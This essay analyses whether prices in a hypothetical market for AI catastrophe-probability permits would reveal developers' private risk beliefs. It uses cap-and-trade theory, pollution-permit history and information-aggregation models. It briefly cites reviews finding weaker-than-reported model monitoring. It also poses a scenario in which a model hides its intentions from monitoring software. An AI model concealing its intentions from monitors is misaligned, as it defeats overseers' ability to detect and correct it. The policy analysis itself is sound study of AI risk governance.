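# Would permit prices reveal what AI developers privately believe about catastrophic risk?

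## What is a catastrophe-probability permit, and what might its price tell an outsider?

Cap-and-trade limits pollution by rationing it. A government decides how much of a pollutant all firms together may emit in a year, issues permits for that amount, and lets the firms trade them. Firms that can cut their emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare permits to firms that cannot. The permit price then settles near the cost of cutting the last ton needed to meet the cap.

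In principle, a regulator could ration a probability in the same way. Suppose it capped the AI industry's total chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year at 1 in 10,000, and divided that chance into 100 permits of one in a million each. Each catastrophe-probability permit would be a tradable right to add a stated amount to the assessed probability of an AI catastrophe in a given period.

No market in catastrophe-probability permits exists, so any claim about their price must be inferred from economic models, pollution-permit markets, laboratory experiments and prediction markets. The idea is interesting partly because AI developers know things about their own systems that outsiders don't, and market prices sometimes combine what traders know. If developers had to pay for the danger they create, the price might reveal how great they think that danger is.

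### One year in the market

At the start of the year the regulator sets the cap. It then examines what each developer plans to train and release, and estimates the probability that this activity will cause a catastrophe. This estimate is the developer's assessed risk. The regulator gives the permits away or auctions them, and the developers trade them. At the end of the year each developer surrenders one permit for every unit of its assessed risk and pays a penalty for every unit it cannot cover.

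In this example, three invented developers, A, B and C, share a cap of 100 units of risk, each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Without the cap, their plans carry assessed risks of 80, 60 and 40 units, or 180 in all, so together they have to cut 80. Abatement is anything a developer does to lower its assessed risk, from adding safeguards to delaying or cancelling a model. A developer's marginal abatement cost is the profit it gives up by cutting one more unit. This cost usually rises as the developer cuts more, because firms take the cheapest steps first. Each further unit costs A about $1 million more than the one before, so its fortieth costs $40 million. For B and C, the cost rises by $2 million a unit. The regulator hands out the permits free.

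| Developer | Assessed risk at first | Permits received | Abated without trade | Cost of last unit without trade | Abated with trade | Permits surrendered after trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 30 | $30 million | 40 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 30 | $60 million | 20 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 20 | $40 million | 20 | 20 |

Without trade, B spends $60 million on its last unit of abatement, while A could abate another unit for about half that. So A sells permits to B until one more unit of abatement would cost either of them $40 million. This is the clearing price, at which permits demanded equal permits supplied. B buys ten permits for $400 million in total. A spends about $350 million on extra abatement, and B saves about $500 million on its own. In this toy case, an auction of all 100 permits would have ended at the same price, but the developers would have paid the regulator $4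 billion.

The penalty caps the permit price. If the penalty were $30 million a unit, with no duty to make up the shortfall later, no developer would pay more than that for a permit. The three developers would abate 60 units, leave 20 uncovered and pay the fine on those, and an outsider watching the permit price would learn the size of the fine.

A developer's private risk belief is its own estimate of the catastrophe probability, which may differ from the assessed risk. Suppose A's engineers think the regulator's method misses something, and that their 40 units are really 400. A still has to surrender only 40 permits. The price stays at $40 million unless the engineers' worry changes what the company is willing to pay or give up.

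### Costs, fears and guesses about the rules

In a prediction market, by contrast, the standard contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks the event is 7% likely therefore expects to profit by buying below 7 cents or selling above it. For this reason, people read a price of 7 cents as a probability of about 7%, though this reasoning does not show how accurate such prices are as forecasts.

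A permit lets its holder comply with a rule, and it makes no payment that depends on whether the catastrophe happens. Its price is in dollars per unit of probability. The price cannot measure the industry's total assessed risk, because the cap limits that total to 100 in a million whether permits trade at $4 million or $40 million. An outsider could interpret the price in three ways.

The permit price may reflect costs. If B invents a safeguard that halves its marginal abatement cost, it needs 28 permits instead of 40, and the clearing price falls from $40 million to $32 million. The price falls because making AI safer by the regulator's measure has become cheaper, even though nobody has learned anything about how dangerous AI is.

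The price may reflect beliefs about danger. Suppose B's safeguards cost the same as before, but its managers grow afraid of their own model. They now prefer to hold it back, so they would accept half as much money to give up each unit of assessed risk. B again wants 28 permits, and the price again falls to $32 million. An outsider could not tell whether B's managers had become more afraid or B had invented a better safeguard. More fear lowers the price in this case, so it would be a mistake to read a high price as a sign of alarm.

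The price may instead reflect expectations about rules. Suppose developers can bank permits, meaning save them for a later period, and everyone expects the regulator to tighten next year's cap so much that permits will then sell for $50 million. Ignoring interest, no one will sell for $40 million today, so the price rises to $50 million at once. The developers abate 100 units instead of 80, use 80 permits and save 20. Their expectation may rest partly on what they know about the danger, since bad news about AI could lead the regulator to tighten the cap, but it may equally rest on a guess about an election.

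Economists distinguish private values, which differ from buyer to buyer, from common values, which are the same for everyone but uncertain. Costs, such as B's own cost of delaying a model, are mostly private, while future permit prices are common. A rival's high bid gives a bidder reason to revise an estimate of a common value, but not of a purely private one. Knowledge about danger could be of either kind. A flaw peculiar to B's model may concern only B, while evidence that a widely used training method is unsafe could raise every developer's assessed risk next year.

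### The nearest proposals count machines and computing power

The regulator would need a method for assessing risk before it could sell any permits. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of loss-of-control risk (the danger that humans lose control of AI systems) as in its early stages at best, with no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game these tests. Permits issued today for a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would specify the risk far more precisely than anyone can measure it.

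Most proposals for tradable AI permits cover something easier to count than the probability of catastrophe. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, comes closest to a catastrophe-probability permit. A regulator would cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs and issue permits in units of compute. Independent evaluations would supply a risk multiplier, so that a developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. With a hypothetical multiplier of one half, a run of 1,000 units would need 500 permits. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the scheme.

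Basing permits on compute is attractive because cloud providers already meter and bill it, whereas rules about what a model can do require subjective judgement. But the multiplier also depends on judgement, so if evaluators cannot measure the danger well, the permit requirement will be wrong even when compute is metered exactly. Christoph concedes that "Compute is not harm" and expects permits to work alongside incident reporting and other rules. Trading is meant to lower costs in the usual way, by directing scarce compute to its most valuable uses and making compliance as cheap as possible.

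The article's carbon example also shows that permit prices depend on how many permits regulators issue. The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005 and issued too many permits in the early years, so the price crashed. The crash did not mean that European industry had stopped worrying about the climate. Regulators later tightened the cap, and covered emissions have since fallen by about 47%.

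Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, aim instead to reduce wasted energy and improve access for universities and small companies. Their "AI Allowances" come in units of electrical power, such as one megawatt, and cover only inference, the running of finished models for customers. Bornstein and Bedi exclude training because they think a cap on it would harm research. A company would receive free allowances in proportion to its amount of computing multiplied by a benchmark for watts per operation. It could sell or bank unused allowances, and would face harsh penalties for overuse.

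In Bornstein and Bedi's model, a company chooses an amount of computing *x*. More computing improves performance with diminishing returns, at a rate that depends on a number *k*, and each unit costs *a* to run. Without permits, the best choice is *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). With permits trading at a price *b* per unit of computing, it becomes (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)). The permit price therefore acts as an added running cost, even for a company that got its allowances free, because it cannot sell the allowances it uses. If *k* is 1 and the permit for each unit costs three times as much as running it, the company halves its computing. They take *b* as given, and no term in the formula represents danger or anyone's belief about it.

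The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen and five co-authors published in July 2026, focuses on catastrophe. It recommends an international deal to delay superintelligence, AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), the plan has countries cap their production of robots and computing hardware, auction permits to build them, let the permits be traded freely, and pay the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". In the scenario, a permit for a single robot costs on the order of $200,000 in 2032 because buyers urgently want more robots than the cap allows.

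That figure measures how profitable robots would be. Growiec and colleagues accordingly analyse the scheme as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, with the advantage that owners find it harder to dodge a charge they must pay before they build. The scenario's writers fear extinction, but an outsider would learn little about that fear from the price of their permits. A permit denominated in probability would at least tie the developer's bill to an estimate of danger, though the estimate would still be the regulator's.

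### What developers know and outsiders do not

A permit price can reveal developers' private knowledge only if they know something the public doesn't. Direct evidence on this comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and has had unusual access to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) omits part of what the company told its reviewers. It also covers a system, named only as Model 2, that the public could not use at the time.

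Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal version of the report. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but examples withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read the full report would therefore have had reason to estimate the risk differently from someone who read only the public version.

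Two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined in more depth how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, the company let the evaluators share their highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other AI developers move faster. If so, a developer has a commercial motive to keep such knowledge from its rivals, and it would presumably have the same motive in a permit market, where those rivals would be watching its trades.

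Access did not bring certainty or agreement. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A private belief about risk may be imprecise, and two groups inside one company could easily hold different ones.

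The gap between what insiders and the public know is not always so wide. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The evaluators stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. A regulator with the same access could factor much of what developers know into the assessed risk, and the permit price could then add only what the inspectors had missed.

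## What does a developer's willingness to pay for a permit depend on?

John Dales first suggested tradable pollution permits in 1968, according to *Efficiency without optimality*, a history of pollution pricing in the late 1960s. Four years later, Montgomery's *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* showed that such a market can meet a pollution target at the lowest total cost. The textbook version assumes that each firm is too small to affect the permit price. Such a firm abates until its marginal abatement cost rises to that price, as developers A, B and C do in the earlier example.

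Suppose a firm starts with *R* units of risk, owns *E* permits, and abates *a* units at a cost of *C*(*a*). At a permit price *p*, its total bill is *C*(*a*) + *p*(*R* − *a* − *E*). The firm minimizes this bill by abating until its marginal abatement cost, *C*′(*a*), equals *p*. The number of permits it already owns doesn't affect how much it abates. Since all firms face the same price, they all end up with the same marginal cost, so shifting abatement from one firm to another could not lower the total cost.

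In this model, the price reflects only costs. A power company's beliefs about how much damage its smoke does don't affect the price, because the smoke mostly harms other people. An AI catastrophe might also ruin the developer that caused it, so the developer's private beliefs about risk could affect the price.

### Adding the developer's own fear

Let *V*′ be the profit a developer expects from one more unit of assessed risk, which is the same as its marginal abatement cost. Let *m* be the true risk that the developer believes lies behind each assessed unit. If it agrees with the regulator, *m* is 1, and if it thinks the danger is three times as great, *m* is 3. Let *L* be the loss the developer itself would bear in a catastrophe. The most it will pay for a permit is then

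*p* = *V*′ − *mL*

If a unit of risk is a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion loss, a developer expects to lose $1 million for each unit it believes it is taking. Suppose one more unit of assessed risk would earn the developer $5 million. If it agrees with the regulator's assessment, it will pay up to $4 million for the permit. If it thinks the true risk is three times the assessed risk, it will pay up to $2 million. But a developer that agrees with the regulator and expects to earn only $3 million will also pay up to $2 million, so an observer can't tell from the bid alone whether a developer is more worried about the risk or expects less profit.

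Other traders weaken the effect of one developer's fear on the market price. Developers A, B and C, who share a cap of 100 units, arrived at a clearing price of $40 million when they ignored their own losses. If each stands to lose $1 trillion and agrees with the regulator's risk assessment, the price is $39 million. Now suppose A's engineers conclude that their true risk is ten times the assessed figure. A abates 4.5 more units, B and C use the permits that A no longer wants, and the price falls by about 12%, to $34.5 million.

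### What a developer can lose

Limited liability protects the other property of a company's owners, so they cannot lose more than the company's value. If the company is worth $1 trillion, they lose that amount as shareholders whether a catastrophe kills everyone or only bankrupts the firm. For a start-up worth $10 billion, *L* is only $10,000 a unit. Its managers would have to believe that the true risk was 100 times the assessed risk before they lowered their bid by $1 million out of fear.

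Managers may care about more than the share price. They would die in an extinction too, and some may feel responsible for everyone else. Any weight they give these concerns when they bid belongs in *L*, which could then be far larger than the company's value. Outsiders cannot observe that weight, so it is a third unknown, in addition to *V*′ and *m*.

The cap may weaken the effect of fear on bids. When A passes up a permit, B or C uses it. If the catastrophe would ruin A whoever caused it, passing up the permit makes A safer only to the extent that the rival would use it less dangerously than A would. A developer that reasoned this way would subtract only the difference between the risk behind its own unit and the risk behind a rival's. If A believes that the regulator understates everyone's risk threefold, that difference is zero and A bids the full *V*′. The simple formula still fits losses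 that A would suffer only if it caused the catastrophe itself, such as lawsuits or the loss of its licence. But alarm about the whole industry, which outsiders would most want to know about, could leave the price unchanged.

The formula leaves out harm to everyone else. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $1 million, an arbitrary but modest figure, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone has an expected cost to the public of $8 billion. The three developers would trade that chance for $39 million.

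In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed charging developers for this harm through "apocalypse insurance". Ordinary liability insurance would fail here, because an insurer that expects nobody to survive to make or pay a claim can sell the policy for almost nothing. Soares would instead have the developer pay in advance, to every person whose life it puts at risk. The premium would be higher the more recklessly the developer behaved and the more value humanity stood to lose. He proposed this as a principle, without saying how anyone would assess the risk. He would also let developers pay partly in shares of the wealth their AI might create, so a developer could promise the public a slightly larger share of wealth that might never exist and not change its behaviour.

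In a permit market, the premium would act as a tax *t* on each unit, so a developer would pay at most *V*′ − *mL* − *t* for a permit. A premium of $10 million would lower the clearing price from $39 million to $29 million and leave each developer's abatement unchanged. With a premium of $8 billion a unit, no model in these examples would be worth running, so nobody would want a permit and the price would fall to zero. Charging developers for the full harm could make them much more careful, but outsiders could no longer use the permit price to infer what developers believe. The premium would reflect the assessor's estimate of the danger, not the developer's.

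Outsiders might add some of the missing harm to the price by buying permits. GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, explained in 1994 that anyone may buy permits in the American market for emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, including environmental groups and private citizens. If an AI permit market had the same rule, a worried citizen could buy a permit and leave it unused. But someone who values their own life at $1 million would gain only $1 of safety by retiring a permit for a one-in-a-million risk, and the permit costs $39 million. Only a charity or a government would be likely to buy many, and its purchases would reflect its own fears, which may have little to do with what developers believe.

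### Bad news can raise the price

Suppose A's engineers discover that their new model can hide its intentions from the software that monitors it. The discovery raises *m*, which changes *L* and so lowers what A will pay. If nothing else changed, the price would fall, as it did when *m* rose to ten.

But the discovery may also mean that monitoring, a cheap safeguard A had counted on, no longer lowers A's assessed risk by much, so A would have to give up more profit for each unit it cut. If this doubles A's marginal abatement cost while its private risk belief stays the same, the clearing price rises from $39 million to about $52 million.

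A may also expect the regulator's inspectors to find the flaw before the end of the year. If it thinks they will add 20 units to its assessed risk, and each unit still costs as much to cut as before, A needs more permits and the price rises to $49 million. A higher estimate of its true risk can offset this rise. With the 20 extra units, the price would return to exactly $39 million if A had also come to believe that its true risk was 21 times the assessed figure. An outsider would then see no change in the price, even though the discovery had badly frightened the people who made it.

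A higher risk assessment does not always increase demand for permits. For example, a model that will make $200 million in profit and carries 40 units of assessed risk makes $5 million per unit. If the regulator doubles the assessment to 80 units, that falls to $2.5 million. Leaving *L* aside, the developer will buy 40 more permits if they cost $2 million each. At $3 million each, it will cancel the model and no longer need any permits for it.

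With AI, the same belief can increase both expected profit and expected danger. A developer that becomes convinced its next model will be far more capable than the last may expect to earn more from it and also fear it more. If *V*′ rises from $5 million to $9 million while *m* rises from $1 million to $3 million, the developer's top bid rises from $4 million to $6 million. An outsider who knew that fear lowers bids would wrongly conclude from the higher bid that the developer had become less afraid.

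### Would the safest developer win?

In 2023 Vaniver, a pseudonymous writer on AI risk, raised an objection to permit auctions. Vaniver worried that if a regulator allowed only three AI training runs a year and companies bid for the permits, they would go to the companies that expected to make the most money from success, when society wants them to go to the developers that informed observers think are least likely to fail.

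The formula largely supports this for permits of that kind. Suppose X expects to make $2 billion from a training run and thinks the run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Y expects to make $1.5 billion and puts its own chance at 1 in 100,000. Each would lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe. X subtracts $100 million for the risk and bids up to $1.9 billion, while Y subtracts $10 million and bids up to $1.49 billion. X wins, although its run is ten times as dangerous by the developers' own estimates. Y would win only if X thought its chance of catastrophe was above roughly 1 in 2,000. The bids therefore take safety into account but give it too little weight, because *L* leaves out nearly all the people who would be harmed.

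A second problem is that each bid reflects only the bidder's own belief about the danger. If two developers had identical systems and profit prospects, the one that took the danger less seriously would bid more, so the auction would favour it.

Catastrophe-probability permits meet part of Vaniver's objection, because a more dangerous run needs more of them. If the regulator's assessments match the developers' beliefs, X needs 100 permits and Y needs 10. X can then afford at most $19 million a permit and Y $149 million, so Y outbids X. If the regulator misses the flaw that worries X, however, and requires 10 permits for each run, X can pay $190 million a permit, even after subtracting $10 million for the extra danger it privately recognises. X then outbids Y again, since Y can still pay only $149 million. The objection therefore still applies to any danger the regulator has failed to assess.

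### Sulphur dioxide and the cost half of the formula

The US market for sulphur dioxide permits is a real-world test of whether permit prices reveal *V*′. Congress created it in 1990 for coal-burning power plants. Much of the acid rain from Midwestern plants fell on New York and New England, so a utility had little reason to fear its own emissions. With *L* close to zero, the permit price should have equalled marginal abatement cost.

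Conditions were also unusually good for measurement. According to GAO, every utility had to install continuous emissions monitors. At the end of each year, it surrendered one permit, known as an allowance, for each ton it had emitted. A utility that fell short paid an automatic fine of $2,000 for each excess ton and forfeited the same number of allowances from the next year's supply. The program covered the 110 highest-emitting plants from 1995 and nearly all the others from 2000.

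Before the permit programme began, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) surveyed polluters about their abatement costs to help it set the cap. *Tell the Truth or Not?* (Requate, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the firms overstated those costs, deliberately or by mistake, which made predicted permit prices far too high. Firms that expect free permits gain by exaggerating their costs, since a regulator that thinks abatement is expensive will issue more permits. If they expect to pay for permits, they gain by understating their costs, because a regulator that thinks abatement is cheap will charge a lower price.

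Requate and colleagues tested these incentives on 623 students in Malaysia, who played firms with privately known levels of emissions. The students exaggerated their emissions when permits were free and understated them when they had to pay in full, though they barely understated them in markets of two or three firms. AI developers who expected free permits would have the same reason to exaggerate their safety costs when a regulator asked about them.

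Professional forecasts were also too high. *Auction Design and the Market for Sulfur Dioxide Emissions* (Joskow, Schmalensee and Bailey, 1996) gives the price projections in circulation when the law passed. *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) adds cost estimates from industry and the EPA. *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices* (Montero and Ellerman, 1998) compares the most detailed forecast, made in 1993 by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), with what followed.

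| Date | Forecast or price | Dollars per ton |
|---|---|---|
| About 1990 | Industry's highest estimate of cost | 1,500 |
| 1990 | EPA estimate of long-run marginal cost | 579–760 |
| About 1990 | Projected prices, second phase | 500–700 |
| About 1990 | Projected prices, first phase | 250–350 |
| 1992 | First two reported trades | 265 and 300 |
| 1993 | EPRI forecast for 1995 | 273 |
| March 1993 | First EPA auction | 131 |
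| March 1994 | Second EPA auction | 150 |
| 1995–96 | Average market price | 105 |
| Early 1996 | Lowest price | just under 70 |

The EPA also offered some allowances at a fixed price of $1,500, and by 1994 nobody had bought one.

The largest gaps in the table are partly due to timing. The highest cost estimates generally concerned the stricter second phase, so they need discounting before comparison with mid-1990s prices. Bohi and Burtraw (1997), in *SO2 Allowance Trading*, argue that the price was low mainly because utilities had managed to postpone the most expensive investments. When they discounted the long-run costs, they got a figure close to the actual price.

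Montero and Ellerman start from EPRI's forecast of $273 and add the factors it missed. Railway deregulation, which had little to do with acid rain, had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheap enough to burn in the Midwest. In their model, this lowers the 1995 price to $173. Plants that joined the first phase voluntarily, together with some extra early allowances, lower it to $163. Utilities also ran their plants with scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust, more than expected, which lowers it to $151. Investments that utilities could not undo account for the remaining drop to $106, almost exactly the average price of 1995 and 1996.

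The last step matters most for interpreting a price. A scrubber takes two or three years to build, so utilities had to commit by 1993, when they expected allowances to cost about $300. Once a scrubber was built, removing a ton cost only about $65, so utilities kept running their scrubbers and freeing up allowances even at prices too low to have justified building them. In 1995 compliance cost $187 a ton on average, and scrubbing cost $267, both far above the market price. *An interim evaluation of sulfur dioxide emissions trading* (Schmalensee, Joskow and colleagues, 1998) concludes that permit prices substantially understated abatement costs.

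So the price reflected the cost of cutting one more ton with the equipment already in place. Similarly, an AI developer that had already paid for secure data centres and a large safety team would ignore those costs when bidding for permits. Permit prices could therefore be low after years of expensive safety work, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that safety had been cheap.

The allowance price tracked the cost of cutting one more ton quite well. Carlson and colleagues estimated cost curves for individual generating units and calculated that, if the industry had cut emissions as cheaply as possible, the last ton would have cost $101 in 1995 and $71 in 1996. Allowances were trading at about $90. The price was low largely because cutting emissions had become cheaper. The study found that lower fuel prices had reduced marginal abatement costs by about $200 a ton in the decade before 1995,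 and that better technology had reduced them by almost $50 more.

Despite the match, the market was not working as the textbook says. Carlson and colleagues put the industry's actual spending in 1995 at $832 million, $280 million more than the cheapest solution. An industry survey gave a similar total of $728 million. Many utilities had stayed out of the market, so the price reflected only the costs of those that traded. Because there are only a handful of AI developers, permit prices could likewise fail to reflect much of the industry if one large firm refused to trade.

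Ellerman (1998), in *Electric Utility Response to Allowances*, describes how utilities first planned as though the outside market did not exist. The Southern Company received more than enough allowances for 1995 to cover what it would have emitted without the programme, yet it cut its emissions by 40% to bank the surplus for the second phase. Experts almost unanimously thought the early price of $130 to $150 was "too low", and some blamed the design of the EPA's auction. The price then fell by half. Ellerman concludes that the young market gave a better signal than the experts did. This is the strongest evidence here that permit prices can reveal costs that surveys and forecasts get wrong.

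The first trades were less informative. Joskow and colleagues observe that the 1992 prices of $265 and $300 were close to the published projections and appear to have been influenced by them. The first trades in AI permits might likewise follow whatever estimate was circulating at the time.

The price of sulphur dioxide allowances fell most steeply in the second half of 1995, after readings from the monitors became public. Analysts could then add up the industry's emissions and see that utilities needed far fewer allowances than expected. An AI regulator could publish its risk assessments in the same way, and traders could work out how many permits each developer needed. But those assessments would be estimates, and no monitor could measure whether the actual risk was equal to the assessed risk or ten times as high.

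## Can one price pool what each developer knows about its own systems?

The price of sulphur dioxide permits fell in late 1995, once traders could add up the utilities' published emissions. If the utilities had traded on what each already knew, the price might have reflected the total months earlier. Economists call it information aggregation when one price combines many traders' private knowledge. This would be valuable in an AI permit market, where each developer has private knowledge of its own models.

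### Prices and scattered knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, and that no central planner could collect it all. Prices let people act on it anyway. If a source of tin dries up, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and manufacturers use less of it. They don't need to know which happened. But an outsider watching a permit price wants to know why it changed, which Hayek's manufacturers don't learn from the price of tin.

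In 1976 the economist Sanford Grossman showed mathematically how a price could pool traders' knowledge. He concluded that in such a market "the equilibrium price summarizes all the information in the market", as quoted by Knowledge at Wharton. Each trader then learns more from the price than from its own research. Aggregation is full when seeing the price is as good as seeing everything the traders know. Economists model this with a rational expectations equilibrium, a market outcome in which no trader wants to change its trades once it has also learned from the price.

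Gale and Stiglitz (1989), in *A Simple Proof That Futures Markets Are Almost Always Informationally Inefficient*, give an example with farmers. Each farmer knows the size of only their own crop. Before selling the harvest, they trade futures, contracts that fix a price in advance. Farmers with larger crops want to sell more in advance, so a large total crop pushes the futures price down. If every farmer sells the same additional amount of futures for each extra ton they grow, the price depends only on the total crop, and anyone who sees the price can work out the total.

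But farmers may not all respond alike. If those with small crops are more anxious to insure, the price also depends on how the total harvest is divided among all the farmers, and a low price could mean either a large harvest or an uneven one. Gale and Stiglitz prove that the price reliably reveals the total only when the farmers' attitudes to risk all fit one of two narrow mathematical forms.

### Who would pay to find out?

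The farmers learn the size of their crops for free, but in 1980 Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* considered traders who have to pay for information. If the price revealed everything, traders who paid for research would do no better than those who just looked at the price, so nobody would pay. But if nobody did any research, the price would contain no information, and somebody could profit by doing some. In their model, the price therefore cannot reveal everything when information is costly.

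In their solution, random changes in supply keep the price from revealing everything. When the price rises, uninformed traders can't tell whether informed traders have good news or there is simply less to buy. Informed traders can therefore profit from what they know, and traders keep paying for research until it no longer gives them an advantage after its cost. As long as some traders pay and others don't, the share of the knowable variation that the price reveals is

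1 − (*e*^(2*ac*) − 1)/*n*

Here *c* is the cost of the research, *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* is the ratio of the variation research can predict to the variation it can't. If *n* is 1 and *ac* is 0.1, the price reveals 78% of what research could have predicted. Doubling the cost of research lowers this to 51%. More randomness in supply doesn't change these percentages in the end, because research becomes more profitable and enough additional traders pay for it to offset the effect.

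AI developers learn some things about their models just by building them, but a thorough search for hidden dangers takes extra money and researchers' time. A developer that could learn as much from the permit price would have less reason to search. A regulator could avoid part of this problem by requiring developers to test for such dangers.

### A permit market with private information

In *Information Aggregation in Emissions Markets with Abatement*, Cantillon and Slechten (2018) asked whether a pollution-permit market could pool what firms know about their own emissions. Their model resembles the first phase of the European carbon market, which ran from 2005 to 2007. All unused permits became worthless when that phase ended.

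At the start of each year, every firm privately receives a noisy signal of how much it will emit that year. It also learns exactly how much it emitted the year before, which the rest of the market learns only in the middle of the year. The firm then trades permits and chooses its abatement. Abating *a* units costs it ½*θa*², so its marginal abatement cost is *θa*, and *θ* is higher for firms that find abatement harder. After the last year, each firm surrenders permits for everything it has emitted and pays a penalty *K* for each missing permit.

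Let *Z* be the industry's excess emissions, meaning its total emissions after abatement minus the permits issued. If *Z* is above zero at the end, there are too few permits to go round. A spare permit saves its buyer a fine, so it sells for *K*. If *Z* is zero or less, there are enough permits for everyone and a spare one is worth nothing. Before the end, firms that care only about their expected costs will pay the penalty multiplied by the chance of a shortage:

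*p* = *K* × Pr(*Z* > 0) = *K*[1 − Φ(−E(*Z*)/√V(*Z*))]

E(*Z*) is the expected excess, and √V(*Z*) is the standard deviation, or spread, of the excess. Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point, measured in standard deviations from the centre.

Suppose the penalty is $10 million. If traders expect the market to end with a surplus of one standard deviation, the chance of a shortage is about 16% and a permit costs about $1.6 million. If they expect supply to match demand, the chance of a shortage is 50% and the price is $5 million. If they expect a shortage of one standard deviation, the price is about $8.4 million.

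The permit therefore works like a prediction-market contract that pays $10 million if the industry runs out of permits. As in a textbook permit market, each firm abates until its last unit of abatement costs as much as a permit.

Uncertainty alone can also move the price. If traders expect a surplus of 10 permits with a spread of 10, the price is $1.6 million. If they expect the same surplus but are less sure of it, with a spread of 20, the price rises to $3.1 million. If they instead expect a shortage of 10, the same increase in uncertainty lowers the price from $8.4 million to $6.9 million.

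### Why it matters who knows the costs

Different combinations of expected permit surplus and spread can give the same price. An expected surplus of 15 permits with a spread of 15 gives a price of $1.6 million, and so does an expected surplus of 20 with a spread of 20. Cantillon and Slechten prove in their Theorem 2 that traders can still tell such cases apart if everyone knows every firm's abatement costs.

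Anyone who knows the abatement costs can infer both the expected excess of emissions over permits and its spread from the permit price, because abatement partly cancels out surprises. If emissions turn out higher than expected, the price rises and firms abate more, which makes the final excess less uncertain. This effect is strongest when a shortage of permits is about as likely as not, because news then moves the price most. When traders expect a huge surplus, bad news hardly changes the price, so firms hardly change their abatement. An observer can therefore calculate the spread that goes with each expected excess, and only one combination fits the observed price.

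The table applies the model's formula to a hypothetical market of 150 firms at the start of the second-to-last year, with a penalty of $10 million. When abatement is cheap, a $1 million rise in price leads the firms to cut about 4.2 more units a year in total.

| Cost of abatement | Expected surplus | Spread | Permit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 15 permits | 15 permits | $1.6 million |
| Cheap | 20 permits | 17.3 permits | $1.2 million |
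| So high that firms barely abate | 20 permits | 20 permits | $1.6 million |

If everyone knows that abatement is cheap, a price of $1.6 million means that firms expect a surplus of 15. If they expected 20, the price would be $1.2 million.

In the model, the price still pools everything the firms know even when none of them knows the true average level of emissions, or when none can foresee the next boom or recession. Before the European market opened, for example, officials hastily estimated how much firms would emit without it, and some of those estimates proved too high.

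Theorem 5 shows that full aggregation fails when each firm's abatement costs are private as well. Traders can then no longer calculate the spread from the expected excess, so a price of $1.6 million fits both the first and last rows of the table. In Cantillon and Slechten's words, a low price can result from "either lower emissions than anticipated or low abatement costs". The two causes should lead traders to different expectations for later years, but traders can't tell from the price which one occurred.

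The failure may be small, because both of those rows imply the same 16% chance of a shortage, and an outsider who only wanted to know that chance would lose nothing by confusing them. But the traders must bid without knowing which case they are in, so the price may not stay at the level it would have reached if they had shared their information.

In an AI permit market, developers' abatement costs would almost certainly be private. The main cost may be the profit lost by delaying a model, which depends on commercial secrets such as a developer's sales forecasts, research plans and estimate of how soon rivals will catch up. The market would also have only a few large traders, whereas the proof requires many firms, each too small to affect the price.

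### Europe's published emissions

Theorem 2 leads to a prediction that can be tested in real markets. If firms' trades have already put their private knowledge into the price, the price should not move when the regulator publishes last year's emissions. Cantillon and Slechten observe that traders in the European carbon market watch the yearly publication closely and that prices react to it. They take this as evidence that aggregation probably fails there. They also doubt that real traders could do the complicated calculation that firms in their model use to work backwards from the price.

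Regulators' first publication of emissions data, which covered 2005, had the clearest effect. *How Do Verified Emissions Announcements Affect the Comoves between Trading Behaviors*, a 2018 study of the European carbon market, dates the publication to 25 April 2006 and reviews earlier research that found the first structural break in the carbon price, a lasting change in its behaviour, after it. Every firm could have estimated its own emissions by the end of 2005, yet the price had not fully reflected the total four months later.

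Later announcements surprised traders less, and the effect shrank between 2006 and 2010. Traders may have become better at pooling what they knew, or they may have needed to pool less, since after the first publication everyone could start from the previous year's official total. The first announcements of each trading phase, in 2006 and 2009, had the largest effects, which fits the second explanation somewhat better.

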